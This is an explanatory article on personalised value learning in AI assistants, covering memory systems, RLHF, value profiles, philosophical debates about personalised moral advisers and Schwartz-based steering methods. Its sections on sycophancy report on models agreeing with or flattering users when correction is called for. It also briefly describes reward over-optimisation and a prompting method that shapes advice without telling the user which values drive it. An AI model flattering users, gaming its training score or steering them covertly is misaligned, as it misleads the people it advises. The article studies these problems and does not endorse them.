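# Personalised value learning in AI assistants and its effects on users' own values

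## Assistants that remember and adapt to one person

A personalised assistant is an AI assistant whose answers depend on stored or inferred information about the user. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 announcement of a new memory system for its assistant ChatGPT, gives the example of a user who asks for help with a few free days in Singapore. Without memory, ChatGPT suggests the Marina Bay waterfront and the food markets. With notes that the user likes wildlife photography and quiet dinners, it suggests a bird park, a night safari and restaurants that take reservations.

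Personalised value learning uses the same methods to learn a user's values as to learn their holiday preferences. The assistant gradually learns what the user considers important, sometimes including what they count as good character, and adapts its advice accordingly. Machine learning supplies the methods, but the subject also belongs to philosophy and psychology because people's values change over a lifetime, partly in response to advice.

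### How a language model learns from human judgements

These assistants run on large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers first train a model on a huge body of text, mostly from the web. The model can then continue a passage but does not reliably answer a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows a strong model at this stage completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model produces George W. Bush's name, then continues with state governors, plant-breeding treaties and the calendar for 2009.

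Lambert describes a three-step recipe for turning such a model into an assistant, which OpenAI established in 2022. Developers start by training the model further on well-written questions and answers, so that it takes on the question-and-answer form. Next they collect comparisons: people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. From these choices the developers train a second model, the reward model, which takes in a piece of text and puts out a single number for its quality. The standard way to connect numbers with choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which takes its name from two statisticians:

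P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores mean an even chance that a person picks A. A lead of one point gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives it an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as likely as possible under this formula.

In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's internal settings to make high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is now one stage of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

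A reward model is one kind of reward function, a rule that scores outcomes and serves in training as an imperfect substitute for what a person wants. If developers push too hard for a high score, the assistant learns ways to raise the score that do not improve its answers, which Lambert calls over-optimisation. Developers guard against this by penalising the assistant for drifting far from where it started.

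In standard RLHF, many people compare answers, and the eventual user is seldom one of them. The training therefore produces a single scale of quality for everyone. A user who wants blunt criticism and one who wants gentle encouragement start with the same default manner, and any adaptation to either of them has to come later.

### Fitting the model to one user

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, define personalisation as an AI system adapting its behaviour to information it has, or can infer, about an individual user. Usually the model is the same for everyone, and the software inserts text about the user before the question. The model predicts its answer from all the text that comes before it, so the inserted text changes the answer.

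That text can come from several places. Users can write custom instructions that tell ChatGPT what to take into account and how to respond. Saved memories, which OpenAI introduced in April 2024, are short notes that ChatGPT saves during a conversation, whether or not the user asks it to. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process called "dreaming", which reads across many past chats and writes a summary of the user. The 2026 version keeps that summary up to date, so a note about an upcoming trip to Singapore is later rewritten to describe a past trip.

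Assistants can also learn about a person from connected accounts. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on a user's files and on apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. Kumari's *AI memory explained* reports that Google's Gemini can, with permission, use a person's email, photos, search history and YouTube activity, and that Apple's assistant searches messages and photos. Questionnaires are another source. Akbulut and colleagues had a language model turn survey answers into a written portrait, in which a high score on a psychological scale for "need for cognition" became a remark that the person likes mental challenges.

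Per-user training changes the model itself. Developers can train a copy further on one person's choices between answers, or fit a reward model to that person alone. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment by Kirk and others in which people preferred models fine-tuned on user preference data to models that only had information about them in the prompt. But a user can read a paragraph of notes and object to it, which is hard to do with a few million altered numbers.

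### Preferences, values and conceptions of virtue

OpenAI explains good memory with the example of a user who tells her assistant that she is vegetarian. When she later asks for meal ideas, the assistant should leave out meat. That one fact is enough for suggesting meals, but it leaves three different things about her unknown.

A preference is a person's ranking of one option over another, whatever the reason for it. Someone might prefer lentil curry to lamb stew because lamb upsets her stomach, because she dislikes the taste or because she objects to slaughter. The comparisons used to train a reward model likewise record which answer somebody preferred, but usually not the reason.

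A value is something a person considers important across situations and uses to judge options. If a user avoids lamb because she cares about animal suffering, the same concern bears on which shoes she buys and perhaps on how she votes. Avoiding lamb because it upsets her stomach would not affect those other choices.

A user's conception of virtue is her view of which traits make someone good and what those traits require in practice. A vegetarian user may think that a good person is compassionate and also a gracious guest. If her grandmother cooks lamb for her birthday, whether she should eat it depends on what she thinks those traits require in that situation. Another vegetarian who cares just as much about animals could reasonably decide differently.

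A value profile is the assistant's record of a user's values, written in words or held as numbers. A note such as "User is vegetarian" hardly counts as an entry. To get from that note to "User cares about animal welfare", which would count, the assistant has to infer a reason the user never gave.

### What ChatGPT has stored about its users

The best evidence on what such records hold comes from *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Eighty regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, obtained their chat histories under European data protection law and donated them to the study. The histories of 65 users contained saved memories, 2,050 in all.

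Users had asked for very few of these memories. The researchers searched the message before each memory for words such as "remember", "save" and "note that", and found them in 84 cases, about 4%. ChatGPT had created the other 96% without a detected request. A word search will miss requests with unusual phrasing, but it would have to miss a great many to change the overall result. OpenAI's help pages gave an example of an unrequested memory, which a user triggered by writing "I prefer work life balance", a preference close to a statement of a value.

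About 28% of the entries contained personal data as European law defines it, and 7% fell into its specially protected categories, most often health. OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT should not store sensitive details unprompted. 52% of the entries described the user's state of mind. Dash and colleagues used a language model to sort these, and its labels matched their own in 93% of a checked sample. Desires, including preferences, aspirations and goals, appeared in 73% of the psychological entries. Beliefs, a category that included values, self-image and worldview, appeared in 11%, so values can account for at most about 120 of the 2,050 memories. Any value profile built from these memories would therefore have to be based mainly on what people wanted.

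It is harder to tell how accurately the memories described the users. On average, 84% of the words in a memory also appeared in the user's history. A language model acting as judge rated 77% of memories as stated or paraphrased from that history, 14% as reasonable inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One user had asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored that the user likes Nirvana. That is a safe enough guess about music, but inferring a trait from a question about divorce or religion would be less safe.

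The "history" in these figures also included earlier memories. When the researchers compared each memory only with the message that had triggered it, the overlap fell from 84% to 47%. Much of the difference comes from earlier messages in the conversation, but Dash and colleagues think old memories may also influence new ones. If so, an early mistake could make later memories look better supported than they are.

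The study covers individual saved memories, which OpenAI now calls the legacy system. The newer summaries draw on more material, and the version that users can see and correct may omit details.

### When a profile invites agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Because the user may be right, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, counted agreement as sycophantic only when the situation called for correction or resistance.

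One study tested 14 language models on 3,298 messages, each written to draw agreement from a model on behalf of a particular invented person. When a one-paragraph profile of that person came directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points. It rose in all 14 models, by 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and by 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference, so whether the profile fits the message seems to matter more than whether there is one. The messages were provocative, the people were synthetic, and the models are older than those in current products. The result therefore shows that profiles can push models towards agreement, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

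Condensing a user's chats into notes may make an assistant more sycophantic. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared models that used a memory system with models that reread the earlier chats. The models with memory systems were more sycophantic, and the step that extracts memories from conversation added substantially to the effect. This could be partly because a note like the one about Nirvana keeps a conclusion but drops the request behind it.

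A common explanation for sycophancy is that human judges reward flattery during training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only modest support for this in three collections of human comparisons. In the collection with the strongest effect, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In the collection with the weakest effect, the two shares were almost equal. The extra agreement was often with users who were right. There were exceptions, such as on the public site Chatbot Arena, where voters clearly favoured answers that agreed with mistaken moral claims.

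Automated judges are another possible route to inappropriate agreement. The same researchers asked a language model to write grading instructions for qualities such as supportiveness, and some of these instructions rewarded validating the user's views. Training a small model on instructions that stressed these qualities produced about 3 points more inappropriate agreement than training on instructions that stressed their opposites. The researchers chose these qualities because they seemed likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen qualities increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

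Any such measure is hard to apply to values. A grader can look up a date that a user gets wrong, but can't look up whether loyalty to family comes before honesty. For this reason, Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave claims that rest on faith or values a separate label. An assistant that supports a user's choice to lie for a brother may be respecting a considered value or flattering a passing one, and its response could be worded identically in both cases.

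### Use in late 2026

ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users and over 100 million paying subscribers, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* reports a billion monthly users for Google's Gemini app and more than a billion for Meta's assistant in autumn 2025, but cautions that monthly and weekly counts are not comparable. None of these figures measures how many people have memory switched on.

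Personal agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions, are newer and spreading quickly. OpenAI launched its agents, called dots, in September 2026 and on 2 December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through the accounts a user connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). OpenAI promises in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that dots "learn what matters to you" and find ways to help before the user asks. Meta reported on its *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up its rival agent, Muse, within a month and a half, and that about a quarter of them used it on any given day.

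An agent of this kind also affects what its user sees, because it chooses which flats to show and which messages to flag based on what it has stored. Research on an earlier technology gives some reason for concern. Akbulut and colleagues cite findings that recommender systems, which select videos or products for each user, can shape people's preferences and values over time as well as adapt to them.

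Learning a person's values is difficult because the assistant can change them in the process. If an assistant notes that a vegetarian cares about animals, it may offer her recipes, documentaries and a local campaign group, and in two years she may care a good deal more. Or she may have been having doubts, and repeated meatless suggestions may have kept her to something she said once. In both cases her profile would match her well, so the match alone would not show whether the assistant had learned her values or helped to form them.

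## What it means to learn what a user takes virtue to be

Suppose Nora's friend Tom is in hospital with cancer. He writes to ask whether she thinks he will be well enough to travel in the summer. His wife has told Nora that the doctors doubt it. Nora asks her assistant how to reply, and her value profile contains the entry "User values honesty".

That entry could describe how Nora behaves, what she wants from the assistant or the kind of person she admires. It could also describe what honesty requires of her, whatever she thinks. An assistant could track any of these, and they could lead to different replies to Tom.

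### Four things an assistant might track

An assistant that tracks what Nora does would draft a message to Tom like her earlier ones, which have been cheerful and vague. But conduct has many causes, and Nora may be avoiding the subject because it frightens her. She may also be ashamed of that. *Are You Sure This is What You Really Want?* argues more broadly that when recommender systems infer what people want from online behaviour, they bypass the deliberation through which people form preferences, and that asking users questions does not do enough to fix this.

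Nora's requests are better evidence of what she wants now than of what she thinks is right. If she types "write him something upbeat", the assistant has a good reason to do so, but it can't tell from the request alone whether she thinks an upbeat message is right or is too tired to write a harder one.

Nora admires her late aunt, a nurse who told patients the truth and then sat with them for as long as they wanted. She considers her aunt the most honest person she has known and hopes to become more like her. This admiration and hope come closest to Nora's conception of virtue, but they are not quite the same as it. People also admire qualities they don't think a good person needs, such as a climber's nerve, and hope for things that have little to do with character, such as being rich.

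What Nora takes to be virtuous may also differ from what is in fact virtuous. The aunt may have been too blunt with some patients, and Nora may be wrong to admire her for it. This distinction requires only that a person can be mistaken about what is right, which Nora already assumes whenever she worries about getting it wrong. It doesn't require settling whether moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks, which philosophers dispute.

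An assistant that has learned Nora's conception of virtue can predict what she would judge good character to require in new situations, once she had thought them over. Its predictions are correct if they match that considered judgement, and her conduct and requests are only evidence of it. Perfect predictions would reproduce her mistakes, so an assistant could understand Nora's view of honesty completely and still give her bad advice about being honest.

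### Two people who value honesty

Karim is also a friend of Tom's, and his profile has the same entry as Nora's. Nora thinks an honest friend does not leave someone with a false belief about something so important, so she believes she ought to tell Tom what she has heard, or at least urge him to ask his doctors. Karim thinks honesty forbids him to lie but does not require him to pass on a second-hand prognosis. He takes Tom's question as a wish for someone to hope with him, and would reply that he'd love to go if Tom is up to it.

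Both might say that honesty matters more than kindness, but they disagree about what honesty is. A profile that stored values as numerical weights could therefore be identical for both people and still mislead the assistant about one of them. *Aligning to Virtues*, an online post about which values developers should build into AI, is closer to Nora's view. It argues that someone who follows a rule against lying may still mislead people, whereas an honest person actively tries to make sure that others understand correctly. One commenter objects that people use the same names for virtues but differ widely over how to apply them.

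Virtue ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that starts from good character instead of rules or consequences. In Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, a virtue is a settled disposition to feel and act well, which people acquire through practice. How this applies depends on the situation. For example, the right amount of frankness depends on who is speaking, to whom and when. Seeing this takes practical wisdom, the ability to judge what a situation calls for. *The Impossibility of Neutral Wisdom*, an AI and Faith essay on AI and practical wisdom, quotes Aristotle's view that nobody can be fully good without practical wisdom, or practically wise without virtue.

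Many virtue ethicists conclude that no set of rules can capture a virtue. Applying a rule such as "tell sick friends the truth if they ask" requires judging whether the friend is really asking, and a further rule about what counts as asking would require judgement too. Their view still allows some firm rules, such as never deceiving a sick friend to get his money. The limits of rules are a serious problem for a value profile that consists of them, but less of one for learning from examples, which is how language models acquire most of their abilities.

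People often learn this kind of judgement from exemplars, the people they look up to. Nora might struggle to define honesty but know at once what her aunt would have told Tom. A profile could therefore store people and cases, with what Nora thought of each. The assistant would still have to work out what she admired in her aunt. If the aunt told patients the truth because they had a right to it, Tom should hear the prognosis. If she told them because they had asked her directly, Nora has to decide what Tom is asking.

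Existing software can list the considerations in such a case. Queloz's *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (2025) describes Kaleido, a model that takes a situation, such as lying to protect a friend's feelings, and generates a hundred considerations, including honesty and the friend's well-being. It filters out the irrelevant and repeated ones, then scores the rest for relevance and for whether they support or oppose the act. Such a list can remind people of something they had overlooked, but Nora and Karim could both accept it and still disagree about what to do. Kaleido's training data came from GPT-4, so its relevance scores reflect how likely GPT-4 was to mention a consideration in that situation, not how much it matters to the person who has to act.

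### Giving the assistant a good character of its own

Developers could avoid having to work out what Nora takes virtue to be by giving the assistant a good character and letting that character guide its answers. *Aligning to Virtues* proposes this for AI in general, recommending integrity, honour, kindness and dutifulness as alternatives to fixed goals, rigid rules or plain obedience.

The training instructions can be very short. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) describes how researchers trained one model to criticise and revise its answers using a general instruction to be virtuous, which didn't explain what virtue involves. They worded the instruction in ten ways, one of which told the model to think of the person it most admired for virtue and do what that person would do. The model had to rely on whatever concept of virtue it had already learned. Such training therefore uses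 the model's exemplar rather than a user's, such as Nora's aunt.

*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a longer set of training principles that draws on Aristotle. Under these principles, the AI puts its own rational virtue first, and helping people is commendable insofar as doing so exercises that virtue. An assistant trained this way might give Nora excellent advice, but it would be following its own idea of honesty rather than hers.

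*The Art of Midwifery in LLMs* (2026) compared several personas for an assistant that acts as a moral guide to its users, in a study with a sample of 360. The "Virtue Exemplar" scored highest for overall suitability, and the paper recommends it as the default, with a weight of 60% in a mixture of personas. This finding doesn't show whether any of the personas would bring Nora closer to her own idea of a good person.

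A personalised assistant still needs some character of its own, if only to be truthful about what it has inferred. Personalisation conflicts with that character when the user's conception of virtue permits something the assistant's does not. If Karim came to think that a kind lie was compatible with honesty and asked for help writing one, the developers would have to decide whose view of honesty the assistant should follow.

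Another alternative is to train AI for human flourishing in general. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, define flourishing to include health, life satisfaction, purpose and close relationships as well as character. They warn that a system with hidden assumptions about the good life could push everyone towards a narrow set of values and justify this as benevolence. They propose "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to help them align their immediate actions with their higher-order goals.

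That remedy comes close to personalised value learning, but flourishing and virtue can conflict. Nora may think a good friend sits with Tom every evening, even if she loses sleep, health and other friendships as a result. An assistant that promoted her overall flourishing would have grounds to talk her out of it, while one that had learned her conception of virtue would understand that she goes because she thinks a good friend would.

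### iSAGE, an adviser trained on one person's record

Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, propose an adviser called iSAGE ("individualized System for Applied Guidance in Ethics"). They designed it in response to earlier proposed advisers, which they consider too static. Some of these would give verdicts from a built-in moral theory, and others would apply principles that the user had picked. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, had already criticised the second kind, arguing that users who only have to accept or reject each verdict get no better at moral reasoning. Lara instead proposes a "Socratic" assistant that questions the user's arguments.

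Giubilini and colleagues think even the Socratic assistant relies too much on introspection. In their view, people partly form their values by making choices, and often discover them by looking back at what they did. They cite Aristotle's remark that people become just by doing just actions. A friend may notice a pattern in someone's behaviour that the person has missed, and iSAGE would look for such patterns in written evidence.

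The hypothetical system would be a language model further trained on material the user selects, such as reflections on ethical topics, social media posts and conversations about moral dilemmas, and perhaps on behavioural data. When the user asked for advice, it would reply that the kind of person who made the user's past choices puts certain values above others, and would therefore probably choose one option over another. It would also give its reasons and a level of confidence. Giubilini and colleagues argue that a user who rejected the description would still learn something by working out why it was wrong.

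Their main example is Alex, who cares about family and loyalty but has a new job with long hours and frequent travel. iSAGE detects from her calendar and email that the gaps between family visits are growing, and suggests video calls before her trips. It also points out that over the past year career and success have become more dominant values for her than family and loyalty. Alex can then ask herself whether she wants to become a person with those priorities.

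The reminder about visits is useful, but the statement about her values goes beyond the evidence. A calendar shows where Alex spent her time, but she may care about her parents as much as ever and need the salary, or be in a probation period that ends in June. iSAGE would be treating her behaviour as a record of her values, and she might believe its conclusion. Giubilini and colleagues themselves raise the related worry that such a system could override people's authority over their own identity and produce self-fulfilling prophecies. They also imagine an environmentalist who learns from iSAGE how far she falls short of her ideals and gives up on the cause.

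iSAGE has a place for exemplars too. It could consult a model of someone the user considers a moral role model, and the proposal mentions the philosophers Peter Singer, Michael Sandel and Jürgen Habermas. All three have published enough to train a model on, which is unlikely to be true of a nurse. There is also a question of what a role model is for. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, in *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, argue that people become more disposed to act morally when something inspires them to, and not when they are merely told how to act. An imitation of Nora's aunt could produce the right sentence for Tom without giving Nora the courage to send it.

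### Lang's two models and the aspirational self

In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, Lang (2025) designs an adviser that keeps one model of the user as she is and another of her aspirational self, the person she wishes to become. The adviser compares the two and gives the advice it predicts will do most to narrow the gap.

Lang gives the example of a user whose homestay host offers her a meat dish. If her aspirational self is a strict vegetarian, the advice will favour declining. If she only wants to be more thoughtful about what she eats, accepting may be compatible with that. Both models have to be open to revision, because people change their minds about who they want to become. Lang calls the difficulty of deciding when to revise them the Anchoring Problem. He proposes handling it through co-reasoning, in which adviser and user give each other reasons before the models change.

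Lang's account of aspiration comes from the philosopher Agnes Callard. On her view, an aspirant is trying to acquire a value that she does not yet fully grasp. Someone who takes a class in order to love classical music can't yet hear most of what makes it worth loving. Callard calls the student's reasons proleptic. Part of them makes sense to the student now, perhaps because a friend she trusts loves this music, and the rest will become clear only when she has changed. A teacher can help her come to love the music but cannot instil that love in her.

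Callard also separates two kinds of conflict. A visitor with one day in town may have to choose between a hike and a concert, but she can love both. An aspiring vegetarian who still enjoys meat has a different conflict, because the pleasure shouldn't count from her vegetarian point of view but is a good reason to eat meat from her other one. Callard thinks deliberation can't settle this, because each point of view determines what counts as a reason. Instead, the aspirant works at understanding the new value until it is fully her own.

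This account explains why advice might help Nora, who wants her aunt's kind of honesty and doesn't yet have it. It also creates a difficulty for the model of her aspirational self. If Nora can't yet see clearly what she is aiming at, nothing she has written fully describes it. Lang accepts that the aspirational self may be incomplete, romanticised or contradictory. To give specific advice, the adviser would have to fill the gaps, most readily with the general picture of an honest person in its training data. Nora could then follow advice towards an ideal that was partly hers and partly an average of other people's.

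Better forecasting would not be enough to bring Nora closer to the person she hopes to become. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* argues that people facing life-changing choices, such as becoming a parent, would be alienated from their future selves even if they knew exactly how their values would shift. Talking to a simulation of that future self might reduce the alienation, but the technology for this is a long way off.

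### The case for a personalised adviser

Lang's case is a comparison with generic advisers, which work from a built-in creed such as utilitarianism, Calvinism or Stoicism. He gives three arguments.

One argument for a personalised adviser is that a user can have reason to adopt it whatever she believes, because it takes its values from her and need not start from a particular creed. A generic adviser ignores whatever in her outlook does not fit its creed, so she would be imprudent to adopt one unless she already accepted that creed at least in part. Few people accept any single creed. They value friendship, freedom, promise-keeping and much else, and even a devoted follower of one philosopher will disagree with that philosopher over details.

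The argument is weak where it claims that people should choose only advisers whose values they already share, since people sometimes go to a priest or a therapist because they suspect that their own outlook needs correcting. Lang (2026) acknowledges in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* that the AI adviser's neutrality is also limited, because it needs some built-in commitments about logic, evidence and how values change. He suggests that developers may need to disclose these commitments.

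Lang also argues that moral problems are particular to the person who faces them. When someone has to decide about the care of a dying parent, the force of a moral claim depends partly on her history. Some decisions are what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls hard choices, where neither option is better, the two are not exactly equal, and the person has to commit herself to one. General remarks about autonomy or beneficence do little to help her. An adviser that knows her history can remind her of past commitments and show what each option would involve in her own life, so its advice should fit her better.

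These premises show that an adviser needs details, but a user can also type details into a generic assistant. Lang answers that a personalised adviser accumulates them systematically. Whether this improves the fit is an empirical question. *Personalized Reasoning* (2025) tested 21 models on mathematical, scientific and social reasoning tasks in which they could ask about the user's preferences. In 29.0% of cases, trying to personalise produced an answer that fitted those preferences worse than a generic one. The models asked 1.42 questions on average, although they had five turns. Newer models may do better, but preferences about an answer are probably easier to discover than a user's conception of virtue.

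The remaining argument is that a personalised adviser leaves a user room to grow. A generic adviser cannot revise its moral views, so it can only defend them when a user begins to doubt them. This is likely to alienate her and may stunt her moral development. A personalised adviser can change as she does, and it appeals to reasons that already matter to her instead of trying to make her care about something new.

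A Socratic assistant defends no creed, so it largely escapes this criticism. Lang doubts that such an assistant could be completely neutral, since something must determine which questions it asks, but the same is true of his own adviser. Callard's work raises a deeper difficulty. If aspirants are trying to acquire values they do not yet feel, they need some reasons that carry little weight with them now. An adviser that appealed only to Nora's present concerns could help her become more consistent, but might not help her much with the kind of honesty she is still trying to understand.

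Together the arguments make a reasonable case against advisers with a fixed creed. They apply less to the kind of assistant most people already have, a general-purpose one that has no single creed and will discuss whatever details a user provides.

### Repugnant values and closed circles

An adviser that takes its values from the user will sometimes adopt bad ones. Lang imagines an aspiring eugenicist who sincerely believes that humanity should eliminate disability, by forced sterilisation if necessary. Advice that narrowed the gap between this person and his aspirational self would make him more effective at something terrible. A milder case is a teenager with vain, materialistic ideals who wants to be an online influencer.

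Lang replies that developers could accept some misuse, as they do with other technologies, or exclude views that fall outside the range of present-day moral debate. Exclusion would deal with the eugenicist but give up some personalisation. It would also let companies decide where the boundary lies, and the range of acceptable debate has included terrible views in the past. Exclusion would not address the case of the teenager. Lang suggests that calling the teenager's values shallow is not so different from preferring one moral theory to another, and that a personalised adviser exists to accommodate such differences.

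His preferred reply is that co-reasoning makes users examine their values, and that people who do this tend to give up bad ones. This may be true of the teenager, who might discover that the attention isn't worth much. It is less convincing for the eugenicist. Lang's adviser tests whether a user's values, aspirations and conduct fit together, and a fanatic's may fit together very well. Lang's rules require users to justify the claim that their values have changed, but not the values themselves. An adviser also has to resist agreeing with its user before it can scrutinise them, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found in experiments that a matching profile made models more inclined to agree.

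The worry about solipsism is that a user's own values could become the only standard for her and her adviser. *Towards AI-Assisted Morality*, a blog post, warns that a tailored "guardian angel" may lock people inside a moral bubble and strengthen their tendency to see disagreement as immorality. Lang replies that much depends on what the user values. Someone who aspires to be a more loving father is unlikely to be advised to spend less time with his family or ignore what they think. If a user's ideal is radical self-reliance, any isolation comes from that ideal, not the adviser.

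That reply works for aspirations that involve listening to other people. But the father's adviser learns about his family only through him. In his 2026 reply, Lang specifies that the adviser should receive communication and data only from the user, so that companies and governments can't steer it. The adviser therefore can't hear directly from the daughter who thinks her father's new attentiveness is a form of control. Her father may report her complaint, but in his own words and with his own view of whether it is fair.

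Queloz's *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025) adds a political version of the worry, that personalised advice may turn injustices into private challenges of self-improvement. An underpaid carer might get help becoming more patient when she and her colleagues need better pay. Lang answers that a user with political aspirations would get political advice. That is a fair answer for such users, but it does not help someone who has never thought of her exhaustion as a political matter.

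### What authority the advice has

If Nora asks whether she should tell Tom the prognosis, she wants to know what is right. Lang's adviser would only tell her what it predicts she would tell herself if she were more like the person she wishes to be. Lang concedes that this answer is not evidence about what is right unless Nora has independent reasons to trust her aspirations.

The concession is honest and removes any claim to moral expertise. But it works only if users remember the condition attached to every answer, and research on AI advice gives some reason to doubt that they would. *Limitations of Computational Morality* cites studies in which people considered AI systems more trustworthy than human advisers, and in which AI subtly influenced their moral judgements. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes a pattern in real conversations where an assistant told users what they "should" and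 "must" do about personal matters such as spending, dating and careers. Users repeatedly asked for its approval and often adopted its moral language as their own standard. Lang's assistant would not issue such verdicts, but a user who wants one may take a conditional answer as a verdict.

An adviser can also have too much authority over what a user's values are. Lang quotes Queloz's example of an adviser that answers a change of mind by pointing to 132 earlier occasions on which the user felt differently. Few people could remember that many. Lang thinks this evidence should be hard to resist, because the user ought to take it seriously if it came from thirty close friends and relatives or from her own journal.

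The comparison works when the records are reliable. But thirty friends remember separately and can disagree with each other, whereas one system selected and interpreted all 132 of the adviser's entries. If old memories influence new ones, as Dash and colleagues suspected of ChatGPT, many of those entries could stem from one early misreading.

### Predicting what a person must decide

Queloz's most basic objection would apply even to a perfectly accurate profile. He argues that people use "What should I do?" to ask two different questions. The first is which action the relevant considerations favour, and somebody else could answer it. The second remains open after the first is answered. Nora may know that everything she believes about honesty favours telling Tom, and still have to decide whether to tell him. That decision requires a judgement about what is most important to her here and now,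 which Queloz argues she cannot hand over to anyone.

Queloz thinks such judgements matter more because values conflict in ways that no system can fully resolve. Someone choosing between philosophy and consulting can list every consideration and still not have an answer. In deciding, she may discover what matters to her, and her priorities may take shape only as she thinks. He therefore objects, in words that Lang quotes, that a personalised model "seeks to predict what the agent must decide".

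Lang replies that this objection applies only to advisers that dictate to their users. In co-reasoning the user still decides, and if Callard is right that deliberation cannot settle some conflicts, the user must decide in those cases. Queloz accepts that AI can help people carry the burden of deciding. So Lang's reply succeeds on the question of who makes the decision.

It is less successful on what the adviser claims to know. The model of an aspirational self is a prediction, and it can be accurate only if there is something for it to match. If Nora has not yet worked out what honesty towards Tom requires, there may be no fact about her view for the adviser to get right. A confident entry in her profile would then be a guess that became true if she read it and agreed. She would have made the decision, as Lang requires, but the prediction would have influenced it.

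Some critics think personalisation should be avoided altogether because such decisions are personal. Leuenberger (2025) favours generalist advisers in *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors*, according to a summary by Queloz. Queloz (2025) develops the idea in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors* and finds fundamental limits in both personalised and generalist advisers. A generalist adviser could set out what Nora, Karim and others have thought about honesty without suggesting which view is hers. But it would not know about her aunt, so it could not remind her of the example she most wants to follow.

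A personalised adviser could record Nora's admiration for her aunt without overstating what it knows, by noting that a question is still open. Lang partly allows for this by having the adviser leave its models unchanged when users have no definite answer about why they now see things differently. But if the model already contains a guess about what Nora thinks she owes Tom, leaving it unchanged preserves the guess. Her profile would be more accurate if it said that she admires her aunt's honesty and has not decided what it requires of her now.

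## How an assistant infers a person's values

An assistant needs evidence before it can record that Nora admires her aunt's honesty. It could give her a questionnaire, read her everyday chats, or train on her choices between answers. It could ask her to state her values or set them herself. These methods differ in how much work she has to do and in whether she could read the resulting record and disagree with it.

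### Schwartz's theory and questionnaire

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz treats values as broad goals. The current version of his theory has 19, including caring for people close to you, achievement, tradition, personal security and the freedom to decide your own actions. Schwartz arranges them in a circle, where neighbouring values share a motivation and values far apart tend to conflict. For example, wanting power over people conflicts with wanting everyone to be equal. The circle has four broad regions: openness to change, conservation (of order and custom), self-enhancement and self-transcendence. The theory treats no value as good or bad in itself, and describes people by how they rank the values.

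Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire measures this ranking with 57 short descriptions of a person, three for each value. One describes someone who thinks it is important to care for nature. Respondents rate how similar each person is to them, from 1 to 6. Researchers average the three ratings for each value and subtract the respondent's average over all 57. A respondent who averages 5.4 on caring and 4.2 overall gets +1.2 for caring.

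The subtraction corrects for people who rate everything highly. It also means the scores measure a person's priorities, not how strongly they hold each value. A person with −0.5 for nature may care about it more than a person with +0.5 who is lukewarm about everything.

Honesty is not one of the 19 values, so the questionnaire could not pick up the difference between Nora's view of it and Karim's.

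### From 19 numbers to advice

*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) describes a system that uses these scores to shape advice. A language model first rates each of the 19 values as central (1), partly relevant (0.5) or irrelevant (0) to the user's question. The system multiplies each rating by the user's score for that value and keeps the two values with the highest products.

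In an invented example, a woman asks whether to accept a promotion in another city while her father is ill. The model rates caring and achievement as central to the question, and stimulation, the desire for novelty, as partly relevant. Her scores are +1.2 for caring, +0.3 for achievement and +0.8 for stimulation. Multiplying each score by the value's relevance gives 1.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The system would therefore base its advice on caring and stimulation and leave out achievement, even though the question is about her career.

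Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared three ways of applying the chosen values. One, targeted prompting, adds the values' names and definitions to the model's instructions. It also tells the model to play down up to two relevant values that the user ranks below her own average. The instructions forbid the model to name any of these values in its answer, so the woman would get advice that favoured caring without being told why.

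Activation steering changes the model's internal activity while it writes. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which it transforms in a series of layers. The researchers ran the model on pairs of answers, one expressing a value and one not, and used the differences between the resulting numbers to calculate a direction for that value in each layer. To steer an answer, they add the directions for the two chosen values to the numbers in the middle and later layers.

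LoRA-DPO trains a separate adapter for each value. An adapter is a small set of extra numbers that LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains while leaving the original model unchanged. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula, scoring each answer by how much more likely the model has become to write it since training began. Here, the "better" answer was the one that expressed the value. Users share these adapters, so everyone who puts caring first gets the same caring adapter.

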